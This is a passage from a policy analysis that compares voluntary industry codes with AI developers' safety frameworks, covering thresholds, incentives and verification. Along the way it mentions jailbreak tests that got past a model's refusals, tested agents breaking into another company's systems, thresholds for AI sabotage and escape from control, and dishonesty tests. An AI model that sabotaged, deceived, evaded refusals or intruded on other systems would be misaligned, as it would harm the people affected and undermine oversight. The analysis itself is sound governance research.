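Governments took between 18 months and nearly seven years to back these codes with law. Critics had also asked for numerical targets, outside checks and substantial penalties. The codes differ enough on these points to suggest which features accompany better conduct, but there are too few to prove what caused it.

### The codes side by side

The table covers seven features. A countable duty has a number and a deadline. Outside evidence comes from someone other than the company being assessed. "No opting out" means a company cannot drop individual commitments and stay in the code. The last column gives the best measure of conduct that does not rely on the companies' own claims.

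| Code | Countable duty | Outside evidence | Results by company | Legal backstop | Costly penalty | Scope set outside | No opting out | Best independent measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU hate speech code, 2016–2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Removals rose from 28% to 71%, then fell to 64% |
| EU disinformation code, 2022 to mid-2025 | Reports only | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | None of conduct; 55% of written answers had gaps |
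| Australian disinformation code, since 2021 | Reports only | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | None of conduct; few figures comparable over time |
| Food companies' pledges | Yes | Partly | Varied | No | No | No | Varied | Studies more often found undesirable effects than desirable ones |
| UK advertising code | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | 96% of alcohol advertisements complied, but only 57% of influencers' |
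| UK drug promotion code, 2004–2012 | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | 597 cases in breach; no breach rate |
| Swedish drug promotion code, 2004–2012 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | 536 cases in breach; no breach rate |
| Australian online safety codes and standards | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None of overall conduct; seven enforcement actions |
| Responsible Care, US chemical industry, 1990–1996 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Members cut pollution no faster than other firms |

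Some entries are judgement calls. The ASA stands outside the advertisers it checks, for example, but the advertising industry pays for it.

The features also tend to occur together. Australia's online safety codes have nearly all of them and its disinformation code has almost none, so a feature may look effective only because of the others that accompany it. Seven features, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and the table has only nine codes. Studies from other industries, with hundreds or thousands of cases, can help separate the features' effects.

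### Companies that sign differ from those that do not

Comparing a code's signatories with other companies can be a misleading test of whether the code works, because companies choose whether to join. Even if no firm changes its behavior, the code can look like a success because the firms that joined already met its requirements, or like a failure because firms with poor records joined to improve their reputations.

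The best-known study of this problem concerns Responsible Care, the last row of the table. The main US chemical trade association created the programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. None required a specific cut in pollution, so a firm could meet the duty to reduce waste by using less office paper. Members graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

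King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and counted a facility as dirty if it emitted more than predicted.

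When Responsible Care began, its members were dirtier than other firms of similar size in the same branches. They were also larger, better known and more concentrated in polluting branches. A simple comparison of members with non-members in 1990 would therefore have made the programme look responsible for pollution that came before it.

King and Lenox avoided this problem by comparing how fast firms improved. Members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results vary). The difference was statistically significant, but not when they compared each firm only with its own record. This second method is fairer to members, but it relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

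The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. Without that comparison, the association could have credited its programme with the entire fall. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the firms outside it. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier than they were, and that their models explain only a small part of why some firms improved more than others.

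Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, gives three reasons why self-regulation programmes struggle. Poor performers join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), members make less effort once they have joined (moral hazard), and firms benefit from the industry's better reputation while leaving the work to others (free riding). All three are easier when outsiders cannot tell one firm's conduct from another's.

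Selection also affects which industries have codes. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes in several American industries, found that trade associations impose them where citizens and governments think an industry is unsafe or cannot be trusted. An industry with a code may therefore have a worse record than one without, whatever effect the code has.

The research on food advertising has the same weakness. Of the 44 studies that Boyland and colleagues reviewed, 14 relied entirely on comparing signatories with non-signatories, and another five did so in part. Comparing AI developers that have published safety frameworks with those that have not would have the same problem, because the developers with frameworks include most of the largest and most closely watched companies.

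### A countable duty with a deadline

Experts on codes nearly always ask for measurable targets. EU DisinfoLab cites Council of Europe guidance, approved by all EU member states, that calls for clear and independently verified benchmarks. The record of the hate speech code seems to support this advice. The code asked companies to review most notices within 24 hours, and they became much faster over the first three years. The disinformation codes set few such targets, and after several years nobody could say whether conduct had improved.

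But the hate speech code set a numerical target only for review speed, and removals rose almost as much over the same period, by 43 percentage points compared with 50 for speed. When results worsened, speed fell by 26 points and removals by only about 7. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because a company can review notices faster without agreeing with more of them. Even so, if the target had been driving companies' conduct, we would expect speed to have held up better than removals.

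Food companies' pledges are a further reason for doubt. Their duties were easy to count, and the companies in the Gulf reported keeping all of them, because the pledge covered so little of what children see. Putting a number in a promise makes it possible to check, which is valuable, but there is little sign that this makes companies behave better when nothing else changes.

### Evidence produced by outsiders

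The clearest comparison comes from the drug industry. Britain and Sweden had similar codes, but only Sweden checked advertising routinely, and it found far more breaches that way. It is less clear whether such checks prevent breaches. Sweden recorded about as many serious breaches as Britain despite its much smaller population, which could mean that its checks deterred nobody or only that closer checking finds more breaches. The same ambiguity affects any comparison of breaches between a code with monitoring and one without.

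The unannounced tests under the hate speech code are more useful here, because they can be compared with announced tests of the same companies under the same code. The companies reviewed notices faster when they expected a test, but removed almost the same share of posts either way.

Inspection also seems to matter when companies promise to police themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied U.S. industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to keep such promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through, which suggests that a code will have difficulty reforming the worst companies. Compliance history is also another way in which signatories differ before they sign.

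After further research, King reached a similar view, writing in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported King and Lenox's findings, the chemical industry replied that it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. The study's emissions data end in 1996, so they cannot show whether these changes worked.

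### Results published by company

The Commission published a score for each large platform under the hate speech code, and most platforms improved over the first three years. Twitter is the main counterexample, because its removal rate did not rise after 2017 despite years of poor public scores. Publicity did not stop repeat offenders in the drug industry either.

Responsible Care used private shaming. The association held meetings at which chief executives could see which firms were lagging, and considered embarrassment its most effective form of pressure. Its members still improved no faster than other firms. The programme also lacked outside checks and penalties, so its failure is weak evidence that shame has to be public to work.

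The scores from the hate speech test have always been published. Publication may have contributed to the improvement between 2016 and 2019, but the improvement could as easily have come from the testing itself or from the political pressure on companies at the time.

### The fall in hate speech results after 2020

The hate speech code kept its 24-hour duty, its outside testers and its published scores after its best year, yet companies slowed down in 2021 and again in 2022. Pingen (2021), in *6th Evaluation of Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*, notes that every round followed an agreed method so that results could be compared, and the Commission used the same method again in 2022. The three features together were evidently not enough to keep performance up. The target may have been part of the problem, since companies could slow down a great deal and still meet it.

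The fall is also hard to reconcile with the view that the threat of law explains good conduct, because the law was coming closer in these years. The Digital Services Act entered into force in November 2022, six months after the test in which companies were slowest since 2017.

While companies were slowing down, they were also answering more of the people who sent notices. According to the European Commission, the share that received an answer rose from 60.3% in 2021 to 66.4% in 2022, with much larger increases at TikTok (28.7% to 74.8%) and Instagram (41.9% to 72.6%). The Act called for clearer handling of notices, including feedback to users, whereas the 24-hour target belonged to the voluntary code. Part of the explanation may be that companies put their effort into what the coming law would require and neglected the voluntary target.

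This is only a conjecture. Facebook answered slightly fewer notices than the year before, while TikTok became more responsive and faster, reviewing 91.7% of notices within a day, up from 82.5% in 2021. A shortage of moderators could also explain some of the pattern. The gap in removal rates between notices from trusted flaggers and those from ordinary users grew from 13.5 to 25.4 percentage points in a year, as we might expect if companies had too few staff and prioritized trusted flaggers.

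### A credible legal backstop

The largest sample of voluntary schemes comes from *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), by the RSPB, a British nature conservation charity. The RSPB searched the web for schemes with enough published information to assess and found 161, more than half of them from the EU. About two-thirds dealt with the environment, and the rest covered topics such as advertising, labelling and safety.

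The researchers scored each scheme as low, medium or high on up to three questions: whether it met its targets, whether the targets were ambitious, and how many of the relevant companies took part. All three matter because a scheme's overall effect is the product of them. If half the firms in an industry join a scheme to cut emissions by 20%, and four-fifths of those firms succeed while the rest do nothing, the industry's emissions fall by only 8%.

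| Question | Share of schemes assessed on it | Low score among those assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the scheme meet its targets? | 91% | 64% |
| Were the targets ambitious? | 30% | 78% |
| Did enough companies take part? | 52% | 57% |

Overall, 82% of schemes scored low on at least one question. Among schemes that ran alongside regulation or financial incentives, or under a credible threat of regulation, 34% had no low scores on the questions assessed, compared with 8% of the others. The RSPB also cites Darnall and Sides's pooled analysis of nine studies of voluntary US schemes, which found that participants improved their environmental performance no more than non-participants.

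The fourfold difference is large, but the study's design makes it uncertain. The comparison group includes schemes for which the researchers found no information about threats or incentives, though some may have had them. Only 16% of schemes had scores on all three questions, and schemes with fewer scores had fewer chances to fail. Some scores relied on the industry's own figures, and the researchers could rarely tell what would have happened without the scheme. The RSPB also campaigns for environmental laws. Schemes with government involvement did better than purely industry-run ones across the whole sample, but not within Britain.

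Boyland and colleagues' review found that mandatory food advertising rules had desirable effects more often than voluntary pledges did, which supports the RSPB's conclusion. The early jump in hate speech removals also supports it, since that jump came while the Commission was threatening to legislate.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the EU disinformation code. As audits under the Digital Services Act approached, companies withdrew from nearly a third of the measures they had accepted. Short and Toffel also found that plants were more likely to keep their promises if they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. A company that signs to escape a penalty gets much of what it wanted as soon as it signs. Their finding does not contradict the RSPB's result, because threatening a whole industry with a law is different from threatening one plant with a penalty.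 But it suggests that threats are better at getting companies to sign than at getting them to put in effort afterwards. Regular inspection after signing seems to matter more.

Public concern is the likely confounder. Governments threaten to regulate when people are angry about an industry, and angry customers, advertisers and employees can push a company to improve without government help.

### Penalties that cost something

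None of the content codes gives a fair test of large penalties. Companies risked only criticism under the EU codes, and the courts have not yet decided Australia's first big case, against Telegram. Companies did have to pay under the drug codes, but the amounts in both countries were too small to show the effect of a large penalty.

Nuclear power is a better example. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox, drawing on research by Joseph Rees, report that the institute was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It could also expose a failing plant to serious consequences. Twice it gave the public regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. But the industry had few companies and little competition,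 so cooperation was easier than it would be among rival chemical firms or AI developers.

The penalty can come from customers instead of the state. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) examined Chinese companies certified under the international ISO management standards. How far these companies complied with the standards depended partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected from those customers. The companies' own abilities also mattered, and capable companies may attract demanding customers.

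King and Lenox concluded that a code may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who are independent enough to judge fairly and who understand what they are judging. They doubted that trade associations could do this job. Competition law often limits how far companies may punish one another, and members could use penalties to hurt their rivals.

### Scope set by someone other than the industry

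Schemes in the RSPB's sample did worst on ambition. Of those assessed on it, 78% had targets that required no more than business as usual or fell well short of the public goal. A company can keep such a promise without changing anything. Food pledges are the clearest case, because companies chose the age limit and which programmes the pledges covered.

Wider rules did better in the food studies, but most of the wider rules were also mandatory, so it is hard to separate the effect of scope from that of law. Public bodies can also write narrow rules. Britain's first binding restrictions on food advertising left out the family programmes that many children watched. A rule has to cover the places where the harm occurs, and an industry has more reason than a regulator to leave some of them out.

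### No freedom to drop single commitments

Companies use this freedom when they have it, as the cuts to the EU disinformation code showed. Australia's online safety rules do not give companies this freedom, and X had to go to court to establish that one of the rules did not apply to it.

Responsible Care is a reason not to give much weight to whether a code forbids companies to pick and choose among its commitments. Members had to accept all six codes to belong to the association, and their pollution fell no faster as a result. The duties were so loose that members had little reason to drop any. Forbidding companies to pick and choose may also make a voluntary code weaker from the start, because its drafters have to write something the most reluctant member will sign. Companies can also leave a code altogether, as Twitter did. And a company that drops a promise may still do what it promised,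 or may never have done it properly.

### The features ranked by strength of evidence

The ranking reflects how good the evidence is that each feature improves what companies do.

| Rank | Feature | Evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A credible legal backstop | Moderate | Companies let voluntary promises slip as the law approached |
| 2 | Evidence produced by outsiders | Moderate | It exposes breaches more clearly than it prevents them |
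| 3 | Scope set by someone other than the industry | Fairly weak | Wide scope usually comes with binding rules |
| 4 | Penalties that cost something | Weak | The best cases come from industries unlike online content |
| 5 | No freedom to drop single commitments | Weak | Nobody has measured what companies did after dropping them |
| 6 | A countable duty with a deadline | Weak | Removals rose almost as much as speed without a target |
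| 7 | Results published by company | Very weak | Publication always came together with outside testing |

The first two features rank close together. The legal backstop comes first because both the RSPB's large sample and the food studies support it, while much of the evidence for outside checks concerns detection. In practice each depends on the other, as the breaches of Australia's mandatory television rules showed.

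Penalties rank fourth mainly because regulators have hardly used them against online platforms, so they could move up the list quickly. We would learn more from a few large fines followed by independent tests of the same companies than we have from all the drug industry's rulings.

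## Triggers in AI frameworks: what counts as a dangerous capability

Under most of the content codes, a duty began with an event outsiders could see or cause, such as a user's notice or a reporting deadline. The main duties in an AI safety framework begin when the developer concludes that its own model has become dangerous. If it never reaches that conclusion, most of the framework never takes effect, so whether those duties ever apply depends heavily on how the thresholds are worded and who applies them.

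### From threat scenario to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company decides which capabilities to track. OpenAI first identifies ways a model could lead to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks a capability most closely only if the path to harm is plausible, the capability is measurable, the harm is severe, nobody could have caused it in the same way without advanced AI, and its effects are immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

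OpenAI describes two levels of capability in each area. "High" means a model significantly increases an existing risk, and "Critical" means it creates a new kind of threat. For example, a model is High for biology if it gives novices with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what they could have done using the tools available in 2021.

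For biology, automated tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release, and include questions about fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. METR lists this aim among the common elements of developers' policies. For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance a score above which the model may have reached the threshold, but the framework does not give these scores. If the results are unclear, the company can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to misuse the model.

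Finally, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. A high score alone does not determine the finding, which also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

Some judgement is unavoidable, because the tests measure something easier than the threshold describes. A model might answer troubleshooting questions better than most virologists, but that would not prove a novice using it could grow a virus, which also takes equipment and practice. A low score is not conclusive either, because better prompts or tools may bring out abilities the testers missed. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

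### How developers word their thresholds

The table compares OpenAI's thresholds with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of biological or chemical weapon | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use one | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating one |
| New kinds of biological or chemical weapon | Lets a well-funded team do without a world-leading specialist | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without human help |
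| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does so for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | High: like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 |
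| Sabotage by the AI itself | Has enough access, trust and ability that sabotage leading towards a catastrophe is plausible | No threshold yet, but under study |

Most of these thresholds would fail the British government's test, which is that equally informed observers should agree on whether a model has met them. If novices completed a laboratory task 20% of the time with a search engine and 30% with a new model, observers could disagree about whether the difference was "meaningful", because neither company gives a figure that would settle it.

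The baseline matters as much as the adjective. Suppose novices succeed 10% of the time with 2021 tools, 30% with the best model already available, and 35% with a new one. The new model adds 25 percentage points compared with 2021 tools but only 5 compared with the best model already available. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, so a danger still counts even if other companies have already released models that pose it. In its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic similarly compares the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

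Other developers have used baselines that rise as other available tools improve. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, the highest threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, so help already available elsewhere would not count. Under Amazon's framework from the same month, helping a non-expert produce a weapon likewise counted only if the help went beyond what other public tools offered. This is a reasonable way to measure the harm added by one more release, but if every developer used it, the industry could reach a dangerous level in small steps without any company crossing a threshold.

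Google DeepMind and Microsoft also defined their thresholds mainly in words in their 2025 frameworks. Microsoft rated models from low to critical. Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels", one of which was the ability to automate, at roughly the same cost, the work of any Google team improving AI. It added early-warning tests designed to raise an alert before a model reached one of these levels. The exact wording of a threshold matters less if the developer starts work on safeguards when the alert comes.

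### A threshold with a number

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, took a different approach in its framework of August 2025. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for dangerous help that it should refuse. This is much easier to check than "meaningful assistance", but it measures something else. The answer rate shows how well the safeguards work, not how dangerous the model would be without them. A new model could be far better at designing weapons than the last one and still pass by refusing just as often.

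Testing a model against a numerical limit also requires a large enough sample. Suppose testers send a model 100 restricted queries and it answers three. The observed rate is 3%, which is under the 5% limit, but another 100 queries might have produced one answer or six. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result. Here it runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the test has not shown that the model meets the limit. If the model answered 30 queries out of 1,000, the interval would run from about 2.0% to 4.3%, entirely under the limit.

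Small samples also give unsafe models a good chance of passing. A model that truly answers 6% of restricted queries is over the limit, but on a test of 100 queries it would answer fewer than five about 28% of the time. If its developer ran the test three times with new queries and reported the best result, the chance of passing would rise to about 62%. With a single test of 1,000 queries, the chance would be about 8%.

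These calculations deal only with chance. The choice of queries probably matters more, so a limit means little unless the developer also says which queries it used. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, which try to trick a model out of refusing. About one in twelve got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI also uses separate filters to catch what the model lets through. That rate would break a one-in-20 limit, but Astra could easily pass the same limit on plainly worded requests.

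Even a true rate of 3% can be too high for some dangers. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, a user who tried 50 times would have a 78% chance of getting at least one answer. The limit makes more sense where a single answer does little damage, or where the developer quickly bans people who keep trying.

xAI set another numerical limit in the same framework, for honesty. A model could pass if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models knowingly make false statements under pressure. Like the hate speech code's 24-hour target, this limit is countable but very lenient.

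### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded this to a checkpoint for further testing and added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Such a model might help build better models, which would build still better ones, faster than the company could test them.

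In March 2025 Anthropic divided this threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it released the previous model.

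Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and replaced the two levels with one. The new threshold was AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into a single year. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant capabilities improving twice as fast. This is harder to reach, because doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double the speed of progress.

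Anthropic illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling that rate would fit two normal years of progress into one, so the improvement would be 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

In July Anthropic revised the threshold again to settle a case the earlier wording had left open. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut yearly progress from ninefold to threefold, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without those tools, but progress would be no faster than before. This does not meet the July threshold, because Anthropic wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and here the trend would probably continue rather than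 accelerate. Anthropic also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A company also meets the current version of the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. This closes part of the gap, since a company with fully automated research would cross the threshold even if the pace of progress stayed the same.

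Anthropic dropped the lower level within two weeks of saying that it could barely rule it out, and no longer has a threshold for automating junior research. The lower level had mainly required Anthropic to show that it had dealt with the risk of a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The new policy has a separate threshold for that risk, which a model meets as soon as sabotage becomes plausible. Anthropic also published each change and its reasons. The separate threshold and the published reasons weaken the case that Anthropic was just moving a line its models were about to reach. The clearest loss is an early warning about automated research itself, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that adding an earlier, more easily measured threshold "may be sensible".

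Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the research threshold, and the term determines when some of its reports must have outside review and when its promises to delay development could apply. Anthropic can therefore change when several duties begin by changing one definition.

### Who decides, and what they stand to lose

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body created to keep the company to its public mission, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

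OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees those decisions. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team behind its assessments. OpenAI denies this.

In both companies, the people who decide whether a model is dangerous are also responsible for its commercial success. If they declare that it has crossed a threshold, they may have to pay for new safeguards and delay a release while competitors carry on. Anthropic described this pressure when it explained why it would no longer promise to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. It argued that if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious developer would lose its ability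 to do safety research.

This pressure can affect a decision without anyone lying. Managers can read "fully automate" strictly, ask for one more study, or give more weight to the test that the model failed. Platforms could also dispute notices in the EU's revised hate speech test, but those notices came from outsiders. An AI developer usually argues only with its own staff.

Companies also have reasons to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Doing so advertises a powerful product, and employees or governments may react badly if they learn that a company hid a crossing. In September 2026, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the first model it had rated so highly. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a US think tank, commented that OpenAI had disclosed unusually well, even against its own interest, but had set the threshold and scale itself and done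 its own assessment. The case shows that a company can declare a crossing despite the incentive to stay silent. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny, and agents it was testing had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the case is weak evidence of what companies do under less pressure.

### When a developer cannot rule a danger out

One way to counter this incentive is to reverse the burden of proof. A cautious trigger requires stronger safeguards unless evidence shows that a model is not dangerous, so an unclear result leads to more protection than it would under an ordinary trigger, which requires them when evidence shows that the model is dangerous.

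Anthropic moved in this direction in October 2024, when it began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. OpenAI has done so in practice. Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), for Bloomberg, reported that in December 2025 the company was already assuming that new models could pose a High risk. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of test results.

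OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. By then Astra had taken control of a computer through a well-protected browser and had combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of it. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, its stricter controls on Astra would have started 25 days later. OpenAI released the model two days after confirming the rating, with stronger safeguards, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

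The precautions used substantial computing power and interrupted work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Many training and testing jobs involving Astra stopped until they met new security rules. Some of this burden resulted from the Hugging Face incident rather than the Astra finding, and OpenAI has not separated the two. If Astra had turned out to be less capable, the precautions prompted by the finding would have guarded against a danger that did not exist.

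The cautious trigger also becomes less informative as models improve. A test can rule out a dangerous ability only if the model does badly on it. Once models score near the top of every available test, a developer can no longer rule out any dangerous ability, and each new model gets the same rating whether or not it is more dangerous than the last. The developer then needs harder tests to tell which models need the most protection.

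OpenAI has not clearly committed to treating a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it cannot rule that out. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, notes that the company has done this "out of an abundance of caution", but does not promise that it will do so every time. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group could decide that a model with an equally unclear result was below the threshold.

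### Why developers avoid fixed numbers, and where they could use them

Developers' main argument against fixed tests is that they go out of date. When Anthropic dropped its predefined tests in 2024, it argued that such tests could miss new risks or set off safeguards too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Astra's results support this argument. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently.

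This is a good argument against writing one test into a policy for years, but a weaker one against publishing the test and the pass mark shortly before assessing each model. Publishing them then would stop a developer from choosing them after seeing the results. Some details might have to stay secret to avoid helping attackers or leaking into training data, but a developer could still give them to an outside body in advance.

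It doesn't apply to deadlines either. Anthropic's first policy required tests at least every three months. In its 2024 review, the company reported finishing the latest round three days late, a small lapse it could hardly have denied. It then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had made teams rush. Much as in the content codes, the countable duty exposed a breach but didn't stop the company from relaxing the rule afterwards.

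Scope is a closer parallel with the content codes, because AI developers choose which dangers their thresholds cover, much as food companies chose what their pledges covered. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, arguing that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. A commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that society could not cope with persuasion at the Critical level OpenAI had originally described, and that a company should track such risks long before they become serious.

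OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* again covers "harmful manipulation", including election interference, because the law required it. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has set no levels for it. The framework also counts a single incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than in OpenAI's voluntary framework. This is one of the few cases in which the same company has written both a voluntary scope and one for regulators, and the one for regulators is wider.

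Anthropic's policy also has a gap, because it sets no threshold for cyberattacks. A model with Astra's hacking skills would not trigger anything in the policy through those skills alone. Anthropic could still restrict such a model, but if it didn't, an outsider could not accuse it of breaking the policy.

Both companies are now adding duties that do not depend on a threshold. Anthropic has promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document why a model is safe before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI is still working on a framework to put this into practice. Deadlines and training runs are much less open to interpretation than "meaningful assistance", so a developer would find it harder to avoid these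 duties by reading a definition narrowly. But a developer could still file thin documents, as platforms did under the EU disinformation code.

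## Verification of AI frameworks: who can check

Anyone can see when a document lacks detail, but readers cannot tell whether a detailed one is accurate unless someone outside the company can check it. The three things to check are whether the framework is adequate, whether the company follows it, and whether the company's test results are right.

Suppose a developer promises to add safeguards to any model that scores above 80% on a test of biological weapons knowledge. If models become dangerous at 50%, the framework is inadequate even if the developer follows it exactly. If the developer skips the test for one model, it has broken its promise even if that model is harmless. And if its staff use poor prompts and get 60% from a model capable of 90%, the developer has kept its promise but wrongly concluded that the model doesn't need the safeguards.

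### Whether the frameworks are adequate

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%, and gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers gave the first scores and two more checked them. Each framework's overall score is the average of its scores in four areas.

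| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
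| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

SaferAI drew its benchmark from industries with decades of practice and deliberately set it above what AI companies do now, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that the company does a third of what is needed. A more useful figure is 54%, which a company would score if it matched the best commitment any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion. That is three times the median of 18%, which makes it harder to argue that stronger commitments are impractical, although no company has yet adopted all of the best ones.

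The companies did worst on looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet, where none scored above 10%. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their plans for models that escape human control mostly described research they hoped to do. Independent oversight was also rare, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

These scores measure what companies wrote, so a company could earn credit for a clear threshold set far too high. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that was graded. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, because it also counted what companies did outside their frameworks. Written promises may therefore be a poor guide to practice. Similarly, TikTok's reports on data access were graded well but did not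 reliably reflect the access researchers received.

### Whether companies keep their promises

The broadest study of whether AI companies keep their promises covers eight voluntary commitments that the White House secured from fifteen companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. These commitments overlap with safety frameworks, for example on testing for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, but they are not safety frameworks themselves.

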